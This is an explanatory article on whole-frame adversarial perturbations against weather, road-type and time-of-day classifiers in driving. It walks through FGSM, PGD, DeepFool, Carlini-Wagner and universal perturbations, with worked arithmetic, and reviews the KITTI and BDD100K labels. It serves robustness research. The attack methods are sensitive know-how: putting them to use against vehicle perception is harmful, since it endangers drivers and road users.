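# Whole-image adversarial perturbations against scene classification in autonomous driving

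## Scene labels and whole-frame perturbations

A whole-frame adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change spread over an entire image that makes a model mislabel it. In automated driving, the image is a frame from a vehicle's camera, and the label may describe the whole scene by its weather, road type or time of day. For example, a frame of a wet motorway after dark should be labelled "rain, highway, night", but a perturbation, often too slight for a person to notice, may make the model label it "clear" or "day" instead.

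A driving system uses labels of this kind to understand its general surroundings. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle can adjust its estimate of braking distance once it has identified a snowy or icy road.

### How a frame becomes a label

A computer stores a colour frame as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in the usual 8-bit format each is a whole number from 0 to 255. A frame of 1280 by 720 pixels therefore holds about 2.76 million numbers. Researchers often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why they write the size of a perturbation as 2/255 or 8/255, meaning two or eight steps on the original scale.

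An image classifier is a function that takes this array and returns a score for each possible label. For weather, the scores might be 0.81 for "rain", 0.08 for "snow", 0.07 for "clear" and 0.04 for "fog", and the system reports the label with the highest score. Training sets the function's parameters, often many millions of them, so that the correct label gets the highest score for as many example images as possible. An attacker only has to make another label score higher than "rain", which can happen while the picture still shows rain and the score for "rain" is still above zero.

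The motorway frame gets three labels because weather, road type and time of day are separate attributes. Li and colleagues treat each attribute as a separate classification task with mutually exclusive labels, so a frame can be "rain" and "night" but not "rain" and "clear". Developers can train one classifier per attribute or a single network with several outputs. In both designs, an attack may change only one label, turning "rain, highway, night" into "clear, highway, night".

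Scene classification is easy to confuse with two other tasks that use the same frames. Object detection gives a position and category for each object in the frame, while segmentation labels every pixel as, for example, road, sky or lane marking. *BDD100K* (2018) describes a large collection of driving video annotated with weather, scene type and time of day for the whole image, and with boxes around the objects in it. An attack on scene classification has to change only a single label, whereas an attack on a detector must hide, move or invent particular boxes, and an attack on segmentation must change many pixel labels at once. A success rate on one task is therefore only indirect evidence about another.

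### Perturbations and patches

The attacker looks for a change δ to the original frame x that makes the classifier give x + δ a different label from x. The change must be small enough that the right label stays the same, so the frame must still show rain, a highway and night. The changed frame, x + δ, is an adversarial example.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a varied set of photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich", although the altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output, and built a fast attack on that idea. In their best-known demonstration,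 they changed an image's label by altering its pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

An adversarial perturbation is calculated, meaning that someone has chosen the pixel changes to push a classifier's score in a particular direction. When Szegedy and colleagues covered images of handwritten digits with random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero. Raindrops on the lens, sensor noise and image compression also change pixels and may well cause errors, but nobody has chosen those changes to shift a score.

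A whole-frame perturbation may touch every pixel but alters each one only slightly, whereas a patch can change one part of the image by any amount and leaves the rest as it was. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the change. They printed a brightly patterned sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

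### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers mostly use two norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Three grey pixels, with one value each, can show how the L∞ and L2 norms differ. Suppose their values are 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 102, 148 and 201. The changes are +2, −2 and +1, so the L∞ norm is 2 and the L2 norm is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. If the attacker instead raises only the third pixel, to 203, the L2 norm is still 3, but the L∞ norm rises to 3 because the change is concentrated in one pixel.

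The gap between the L∞ and L2 norms is much larger on a full frame. If every one of the 2.76 million numbers in a 1280-by-720 frame changes by 2, the L∞ norm is still only 2, while the L2 norm is about 3,325. Turning about 57 pixels from pure black to pure white, and changing nothing else, would give the same L2 norm. An L∞ limit therefore suits whole-frame perturbations, since it forces the attacker to spread the change thinly. L2 norms also grow with image size, so they are hard to compare across resolutions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting the average squared change per value.

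An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest change it may make, measured in a chosen norm. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish attacks that do as much damage as they can within a fixed budget from attacks that search for the smallest change that works. They compared 16 models, most of them with some defence, and found that the ranking could change with the budget, so they warn against judging a model at only one.

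### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each score. In a black-box attack the attacker does not. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks by what is left to work with. Some attackers can send images to the model and read off its scores, some get only the final label, and some cannot query the model at all. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, files white-box and black-box attacks alike under "evasion".)

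An attacker with no access at all to the target model has to compute the perturbation on a stand-in model and hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that it often does, even between networks trained on separate sets of images. But when they fed perturbed digits made for one classifier to another, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose in advance. If the time-of-day labels are "day", "night" and "dawn or dusk", an untargeted attack on the motorway frame can succeed with either of the two wrong labels, but an attack targeting "day" fails if the classifier outputs "dawn or dusk". With only two labels, the two kinds of attack have the same goal.

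Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, which is hard to do against a camera that delivers many frames a second. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the output on many different images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed such patterns from 10,000 photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. On photographs not used in the computation, the patterns changed the label 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the network. A pattern made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks. The study used ordinary photographs of objects and animals rather than traffic.

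### Ten frames, and how to count them

Suppose a tester has ten frames that all show rain, and runs a weather classifier on them before and after an attack.

| Frames | Label before the attack | Label after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | rain | rain |
| 3–7 | rain | clear |
| 8 | rain | snow |
| 9 | clear | clear |
| 10 | snow | rain |

Clean accuracy is the share of frames labeled correctly before the attack, here eight out of ten, or 80%. Accuracy under attack is the share labeled correctly afterwards. It is 30% here because only frames 1, 2 and 10 are correct, and frame 10 is correct only by luck.

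The attack success rate should count only the errors that the attack caused. The classifier labeled eight frames correctly before the attack and mislabeled six of them (frames 3 to 8) after it, so the success rate is 75%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculate the rate this way, as do Dong and colleagues for untargeted attacks. Counting every wrong label after the attack would give seven out of ten, but would include frame 9, which the classifier had mislabeled before the attack.

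Scene classifiers can make many errors even without an attack. The baseline classifier in *BDD100K* averaged only about 50 to 60% accuracy across weather and scene types. If every misclassified frame counted as a success, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 40 to 50% against this classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the frames that the classifier got right, so the attack cannot accidentally correct frame 10, and accuracy under attack is 20%. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, or 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. If the attack runs on every frame, accidental corrections hide part of the damage, an effect that *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports.

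Other papers calculate success rates differently, so the same ten frames give different figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the successes by all the images, so the six spoiled frames give 60%. The "fooling ratio" of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counts any change of label, so it includes frame 10, where the attack corrected an error, and comes to 70%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count every image that ends up with the chosen label. If the target was "clear", that includes frames 3 to 7 and frame 9, which was already "clear". *AdvScene* (2026), a study of patches in reconstructed scenes, addresses the problem by reporting an "attack gain" that separates failures caused by the attack from those that a difficult view causes anyway.

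### What driving research has tested

Driving research on adversarial examples began mainly with objects on the road. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers, made to look like graffiti, that caused a classifier to classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Patches and stickers have remained popular because an attacker can print them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* uses patches on the stated grounds that perturbing a whole image is not feasible in the real world.

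Researchers have since attacked many other parts of a driving system. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, trajectory prediction, laser scanning, lane segmentation and the mapping of the vehicle's surroundings, but not scene labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concentrates on traffic signs and distance estimation, and does not cover scene labels either. *UniAda* (2026) uses a universal perturbation, but against models that output a steering angle and an acceleration.

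Few studies test driving scene labels directly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) noted this shortage in *Adversarial Attack Against Scene Recognition System for Unmanned Vehicles* and tried to address it using the KITTI driving dataset. Despite the paper's title, they attacked a classifier of object types, whose seven categories were car, van, truck, pedestrian, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) sorts frames by weather, scene and time of day, but it uses the scene labels only to group its results on how simulated electromagnetic interference affects object detection and the segmentation of drivable road.

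Outside driving, results differ on how easy it is to attack models that give one answer for the whole image. In visual place recognition, a model matches a picture to a known location. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that a change of 1/255 per pixel value was enough to reduce the share of correct first matches to 0.2% or less for two models on four test sets. *ALA* (2022) tested a standard whole-image attack on Places-365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, and found that it succeeded less than 80% of the time on the model it was computed for and rarely transferred to others. A weather classifier chooses from far fewer answers than the models in either of these tasks, perhaps half a dozen, and neither figure can replace a test on "rain, highway, night".

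## Why a small change to every pixel can change the label

The arithmetic behind a whole-frame perturbation is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its score is

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is the list of n pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is the list of weights. Suppose that a positive score means "rain" and a negative score means "clear". An attacker who may change each value by at most ε, and who wants a lower score, should reduce every value that has a positive weight and increase every value that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score down, nothing cancels, and the total drop is

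ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same whatever the image size, but n grows with every added pixel, and a camera frame has many pixels.

### A worked example

A colour frame of 1242 by 375 pixels, the usual size in the KITTI driving dataset, has 1,397,250 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and the attacker can change each value by one step on the 8-bit scale, so ε = 1/255. Changing a single value can then shift the score by only 0.0000004, but changing all of them can shift it by 0.0001 × 1,397,250 ÷ 255, or about 0.55.

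A shift of 0.55 changes the label only if the original score was within 0.55 of zero. A frame that scored 0.4 for "rain" becomes "clear", while a frame that scored 2 keeps its label until the attacker can move each value by four steps. The real shift is often a little smaller, because no value can go below 0 or above 1. In a night frame, many values are already close to 0, so the attacker can't lower some of them by the full amount.

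Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 1/255, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.0005. The calculated perturbation shifts the score about 1,182 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values, although both change every value by the same amount and have identical L∞ and L2 norms. A classifier can therefore cope with sensor noise and still fail against a much fainter calculated pattern.

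That factor of 1,182 is the most an attacker can gain, and it requires weights of equal size. If only a tenth of the values had any weight, each weight being ten times as large, the calculated perturbation would still shift the score by 0.55, but its advantage over noise would drop to about 374. Rain and darkness affect nearly the whole picture, so a scene classifier may spread its weights more evenly than a classifier that detects one small object. That would suit a whole-frame attack, but the more even spread is a guess about trained scene classifiers, not a measurement.

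### Following the slope of a network

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. At any given image, though, one can compute how much the output would change if each pixel value changed very slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and an attacker can use it in place of w. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does exactly that:

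x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that is low when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y a high score, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so nearly every pixel value moves by the full ε. To make the network predict a particular label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for t. The correct label isn't available while a vehicle is driving, but Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* that the attacker can use the network's own prediction instead.

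FGSM needs only one gradient, so it takes little compute. For a linear classifier with two labels, it produces the most damaging change possible within the size limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient may be different once every pixel has moved. An FGSM test therefore measures the damage done by one straight step. If the label doesn't change, a better-chosen perturbation of the same size may still change it.

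Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where L is again the loss, α is the size of a step and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The value may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the slope keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. If the slope reverses along the way, because the other pixels have changed in the meantime, the value goes back down. FGSM has no such second chance, and is simply PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image.

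PGD estimates the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. It can stop before finding the worst perturbation, so testers usually run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses were similar, even though the perturbations were far apart. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss. Their images were handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with a few thousand values at most, and they accepted that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist. Because PGD can miss such perturbations, accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack. Certified robustness gives a lower limit, since it relies on a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

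### Measuring the distance to another label

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget, whereas DeepFool estimates the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, whose decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way to a flat surface is straight towards it, so the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm is

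r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. In the KITTI example ‖w‖₂ is about 0.118, so a frame with a score of 0.4 lies about 3.4 from the boundary. Spread over 1.4 million values, that is less than three quarters of one 8-bit step each.

With more than two labels there are several boundaries, and DeepFool picks the nearest. For each rival label k it divides the gap between the two scores by the steepness with which that gap can close:

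distance to k ≈ |f_k(x) − f_current(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_current(x)‖₂

Suppose a frame is labeled "rain". "Snow" trails by 1.2 points with a slope of 0.2, and "clear" trails by 2 points with a slope of 0.5. Dividing each gap by its slope gives a distance of 6 for "snow" and 4 for "clear", so "clear" is the easier target even though "snow" has the higher score. These distances are estimates because a network's boundaries are curved. DeepFool therefore steps to the estimated boundary, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes, then overshoots by 2% to land on the far side.

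DeepFool's result estimates how close a frame is to being mislabelled. The estimate can be too large, because the method moves towards the boundary that appears nearest at each step, which doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. On networks for ordinary photographs, its perturbations were still at least ten times smaller than FGSM's. That comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because it used the L2 norm, for which FGSM is not designed. It also used the same ε for FGSM on every image, set large enough to change 90% of the labels.

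Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also looks for a small change, but towards a label that the attacker has chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

with

g(x′) = max(largest Z_i(x′) among the other labels − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z stands for the logits, the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities, and t is the target label. If "rain" has a logit of 5 and the target "clear" has 3, g is 2, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, which gives a more confident error.

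The constant c balances the two aims. At c = 0 the best solution is to change nothing, while a very large c favors the target label so strongly that the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries a range of values to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u, which can take any value. The attack needs thousands of gradient steps where FGSM needs one, but the L2 norm of the resulting δ is a fairly tight estimate of the distance to the chosen label. As with DeepFool, the search may miss a smaller perturbation.

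### One pattern for many frames

In the linear example, the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same pattern pushes every rainy frame towards "clear". This is called a universal perturbation. It is less obvious that a deep network should have one, because its slopes differ from image to image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues require a universal perturbation v to stay within a norm limit, ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and to change the label on at least a chosen share of images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any image x for which x + v already has a new label. For each remaining image, it uses DeepFool to compute the smallest extra change that takes x + v over the boundary, adds this to v, and scales or clips the result back to the limit. It repeats the pass until v changes enough labels. The share of images whose labels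 change, called the "fooling rate", measures how widely a weakness is shared across images, while DeepFool's distance describes a single image.

On one network, a universal perturbation with about 4% of the L2 norm of a typical photograph changed 85% of the labels, while random vectors of the same norm changed 10%. No single pattern could do much better than noise if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore computed the shortest path to the boundary for many images, and found that most of these paths lay close to a small set of shared directions. Even a random mixture of the 100 leading directions changed 38% of the labels on new images. So a deep network shares some of the linear classifier's weakness, although it has many harmful directions instead of one.

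Large frames make universal patterns harder to compute in one respect. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that the attacker has to choose a number for every pixel, so a high-resolution pattern computed from few images may fit those images and fail on new ones. They averaged the gradient over the whole set of street scenes before each step. For small sets, they proposed repeating one small tile across the frame, which leaves fewer numbers to choose.

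### Why L2 figures depend on image size

L2 norms grow with image size because a perturbation that changes each of n values by ε has an L2 norm of ε√n. With ε = 8/255, the figures are:

| Image size | Values | L2 norm | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.00098 |
| 1242 × 375 (KITTI) | 1,397,250 | 37.1 | 0.00098 |
| 1280 × 720 | 2,764,800 | 52.2 | 0.00098 |

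An L2 budget of 12 allows eight steps per value on the 224-pixel image but fewer than three on the full KITTI frame.

Comparing L2 norms across image sizes can be misleading. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes, trained a separate model for each size, and measured the smallest average squared change that mislabeled 90% of the images. For one adversarially trained model on photographs of food, this value fell from 0.000316 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400 × 400. The equivalent L2 norm rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The L2 norm therefore makes the model for larger images look more than twice as robust, even though the typical pixel needed to change less than half as much.

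DeepFool's robustness score avoids most of the problem because it divides the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the image, and both grow with √n. But dividing by the image norm has a drawback for scene labels, because night frames have low pixel values and therefore small norms. The same perturbation counts as larger on a night frame than on a bright one.

### Resizing, cropping and rounding

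Most classifiers process a camera frame before classifying it. A common first step is to resize it, for instance to 224 × 224 pixels, so each pixel of the small image stands for about nine pixels of the KITTI frame. If the resizing averages those nine pixels, independent noise in them shrinks to about a third of its amplitude, and a calculated pattern that alternates between positive and negative over short distances largely cancels out.

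An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this loss by computing the gradient through the resizing step, back to the original pixels, and moving all nine in the same direction, so that their average moves by the full ε. The same perturbation then has an L2 norm of 37 on the original frame and 12 after resizing. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones, so in a strong reduction it ignores many pixels, and the attacker can leave those unchanged.

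Cropping removes part of the perturbation along with part of the scene. A common preprocessing method for photographs scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224. On a KITTI frame, this keeps less than a quarter of the picture, so changes near the left and right edges have no effect. If the crop moves from frame to frame, a pattern computed for one position no longer lines up with the network's input, and the attacker has to find one that works on average across many positions.

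Rounding matters most for the smallest perturbations. An 8-bit image can only store whole steps of 1/255, so rounding preserves an FGSM change of 8/255 but removes any change of less than half a step. In the linear example, a frame with a score of 0.2 needs a change of only 0.37 of a step per value, which rounding would erase. The attacker could instead change about 37% of the values by one whole step. This has the same effect on the score but gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm.

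DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack can change pixel values by fractions of a step, which ordinary image files can't store. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their results to whole steps. When rounding made the attack fail, they adjusted single values to fix it, which worked every time. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report some even smaller changes. On 400-pixel food photographs, a typical change of about a third of a step was enough to fool one undefended model. If that change were spread evenly, it would be lost when the image was saved as an ordinary file.

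### Competing explanations

The formulas show how to find a perturbation once a network has steep enough slopes, but not why training produces such networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have not reached a consensus on the reason.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to local linearity. Many networks are built from linear or nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train, so small changes add up much as they do in w·x. The success of FGSM supports this explanation. So does a result from Carlini and Wagner, who moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly. Local linearity also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from similar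 data, a perturbation that changes one network's label should often change another's. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 85% of the time.

The strict version of this account does not hold for deep networks. It requires an image and its FGSM version to lie in the same linear region, where the network behaves exactly like one linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, which could not happen in a linear model. One large step also often fails where many small ones succeed, particularly if the attacker wants a specific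 label out of a thousand. A looser version could still hold, because the network's output can bend many times along a path and still be nearly linear overall. This would also fit the almost linear rise that Carlini and Wagner measured.

Another explanation is that a classifier learns whatever predicts the label, including faint patterns that people do not notice. For example, a camera may produce more grain in the dark, and a time-of-day classifier could learn to use that grain as a sign of night. The grain would help predict the label, but an attacker could add or remove it with tiny changes to the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They perturbed training images towards a wrong label, gave them that wrong label, and trained a new network on the result. To a person the training set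 looked mislabelled throughout, yet the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained information about the labels.

The resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues offer some weaker support for the fragile-features account. Larger images were easier to attack in all three of their datasets, but the effect was greatest when the task was to identify which AI generator had made an image, which probably depends on faint traces. The fragile-features account is compatible with local linearity, because it concerns which patterns a network picks up, while the linear account concerns the way many small changes to those patterns add up to a large change in score.

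Other researchers look to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If all possible images form a cube with one dimension per pixel value, any region that fills less than half of the cube has almost all of its points close to its edge. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, turns this into a probability. For any classifier, an image from a given class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby with a probability of at least

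1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where γ is the average squared change and U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. For a KITTI frame and changes of 1/255, the factor that multiplies U is about 10⁻³¹. If images of rain were spread widely over the cube, U would be modest and nearly every one of them would have an adversarial example.

Real images are not spread out this way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class fills and found that the volume shrinks at least exponentially as dimensions are added, so U grows roughly as e^(λn). The theorem then gives a useful bound only if πγ is greater than λ. At 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged between 2.3 and 2.9, while πγ was only about 0.002 even for the model that needed the largest changes in their untargeted tests. The lower bound is therefore negative and uninformative. This does not prove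 that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to lie far enough apart, which is hard to check for real images.

In practice, larger images are still easier to attack. Across the three datasets, the average squared change needed to fool the most robust models fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between 64 and 400 pixels. The linear arithmetic alone does not guarantee this. If a camera doubles its resolution in each direction, four pixels cover the piece of sky that one covered before, and a classifier that cut each weight to a quarter would be exactly as hard to attack as before. Trained networks evidently do not fully compensate for the extra pixels. One of the models resized every image to 224 pixels before classifying it and still became easier to attack as the original images got larger, so the number of values the network receives cannot be the only cause.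 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

Two further explanations concern where the training images lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* recounts Tanay and Griffin's 2016 argument that a decision boundary can tilt until it runs very close to the images. They argued that this can happen in directions where real images hardly vary, because training gives little guidance there. In 2019, Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples that still resemble real images. This weakened the other explanation, that networks fail only on inputs that no longer resemble real images.

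None of these accounts predicts how large a perturbation a particular weather classifier can withstand, because that depends on the classifier's margins and slopes, which have to be measured. A scene classifier has few labels, so it has fewer boundaries near each frame than a classifier with a thousand categories, which could make it harder to attack. But forcing a specific wrong label may not be much harder than forcing any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as image size increased.

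### From an array of numbers to a moving car

Every formula in this section adds δ directly to the image's pixel values. *The Attack Generator*, by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, calls this a digital data feed and distinguishes it from physical attacks, in which the attacker can only place something in front of the camera. The paper also lists a spatial constraint, which limits the attacker to part of the image. A whole-frame perturbation in its usual form needs a digital data feed and no spatial constraint.

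An attacker could get that kind of access by breaking into the vehicle's software or by tampering with images before they reach it. Bär and colleagues suggest that cooperative perception, in which vehicles send each other sensor data by radio, might also give an attacker access. From outside the vehicle, the attacker would have to change more than a million values by a few steps each, all with the correct sign, through the lens and sensor of a moving car. The formulas don't account for exposure, focus or motion, so they can't be used to determine whether this is possible.

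An attacker can compute a universal perturbation before the car arrives because it doesn't depend on the particular image. Metzen and colleagues describe this independence as a prerequisite for a physical attack and leave the other prerequisites to future work. The pattern must still reach the camera's pixels with its tiny differences intact, and only tests with real cameras can show whether it does.

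## What the image-level labels in KITTI and other driving datasets record

The labels in a dataset determine what researchers can learn from attacking a classifier. KITTI, the best-known dataset in this research, has labels for objects but not for weather or time of day. BDD100K and Honda Scenes have labels for whole frames, but those labels also have problems.

### What KITTI contains

In *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun (2012) introduced KITTI as a set of benchmarks for stereo vision, optical flow (the apparent motion of pixels between frames), visual odometry (working out the car's movement from its cameras) and object detection. They recorded it from a car with four video cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite-based positioning system. According to the project's description, reproduced in V7's *KITTI Vision Benchmark*, the team drove around the German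 city of Karlsruhe, in rural areas and on highways. An image shows up to 15 cars and 30 pedestrians.

None of KITTI's official tasks is scene classification. Its object benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, and the *Object Detection Evaluation* scores detectors by how well their boxes overlap the annotated ones. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Kitti* gives 80,256 labelled objects in total, a little over five per image. *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* (Geiger, 2012) lists eight classes (car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous) and mentions 22 annotators for the 3D labels.

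Geiger and colleagues released only the training labels and use the test labels to score submissions on their own server. Anyone who wants to test a classifier locally therefore has to split the 7,481 labelled training images. TensorFlow's *kitti* dataset, for example, uses 6,347 for training, 423 for validation and 711 for testing.

KITTI's website also offers the raw recordings, sorted into City, Residential, Road, Campus and Person. These categories are the closest thing KITTI has to scene labels, but each one applies to a whole recording. "Person" describes what the camera filmed, while the other four describe where it was.

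### One street frame, three labels

A KITTI frame from a recording in the Residential group might show a parked van taking up much of the right-hand side, two cars further down the road, and a cyclist coming towards the camera. The frame would have four bounding boxes but no label for the whole image, so a researcher who wants to train an image classifier has to create one. Three ways of doing this are common.

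One way to get image-level labels from KITTI is to crop each object. A frame showing a van, two cars and a cyclist becomes four small images, each with one label. If the van's box measures 200 by 150 pixels, its crop holds 90,000 values, about 6% of the 1.4 million in the full frame. An attack can change every pixel of that crop and leave 94% of the frame unchanged. On the vehicle, this would be a faint change to one region of the camera image, so a successful attack on the crop is not evidence about whole-frame perturbations.

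The researcher could instead keep the full frame and label it by its main object. The label then depends on how the main object is chosen, since the largest box gives "van" and the most common class gives "car". The attacker can change the whole frame, but moving the prediction from "van" to "car" means less than it seems to, because the new label is still true of something in the picture.

The last option is to use the recording's group, which gives "residential". This is a real scene label, but nobody checked it against this particular frame. If the car crossed a busy main road during the recording, the frames from the crossing are labelled "residential" too. Because all frames in a recording share one labelling decision, a test on thousands of frames may rest on only a few dozen independent labels.

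Wang and colleagues don't explain how they gave each image a single label, though their seven object types could only have come from cropping out individual objects or labeling each image by its main object.

### BDD100K

*BDD100K* contains 100,000 videos, each 40 seconds long, from more than 50,000 rides that drivers uploaded in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of each video. The official split has 70,000 videos for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing.

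*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) counts the weather, place and time-of-day labels in the training and validation sets, which are the only public ones. In the table of summed counts below, the first three columns divide the training images by time of day, and the training totals include a few images with no time-of-day label.

| Weather | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night | All training | All validation |
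|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,454 | 2,004 | 22,884 | 37,344 | 5,346 |
| Overcast | 7,551 | 1,147 | 72 | 8,770 | 1,239 |
| Snowy | 2,862 | 436 | 2,249 | 5,549 | 769 |
| Rainy | 2,522 | 328 | 2,208 | 5,070 | 738 |
| Partly cloudy | 4,262 | 570 | 49 | 4,881 | 738 |
| Foggy | 48 | 15 | 67 | 130 | 13 |
| Undefined | 7,029 | 527 | 442 | 8,119 | 1,157 |

More than half of the training images are labelled "clear", and almost none are labelled foggy. The scene labels are just as uneven, with 43,516 images of city streets, 17,379 of highways and 8,074 of residential streets, but only 377 of parking lots, 129 of tunnels and 27 of gas stations. Time of day is better balanced, with 36,728 images taken by day, 27,971 at night and 5,027 at dawn or dusk.

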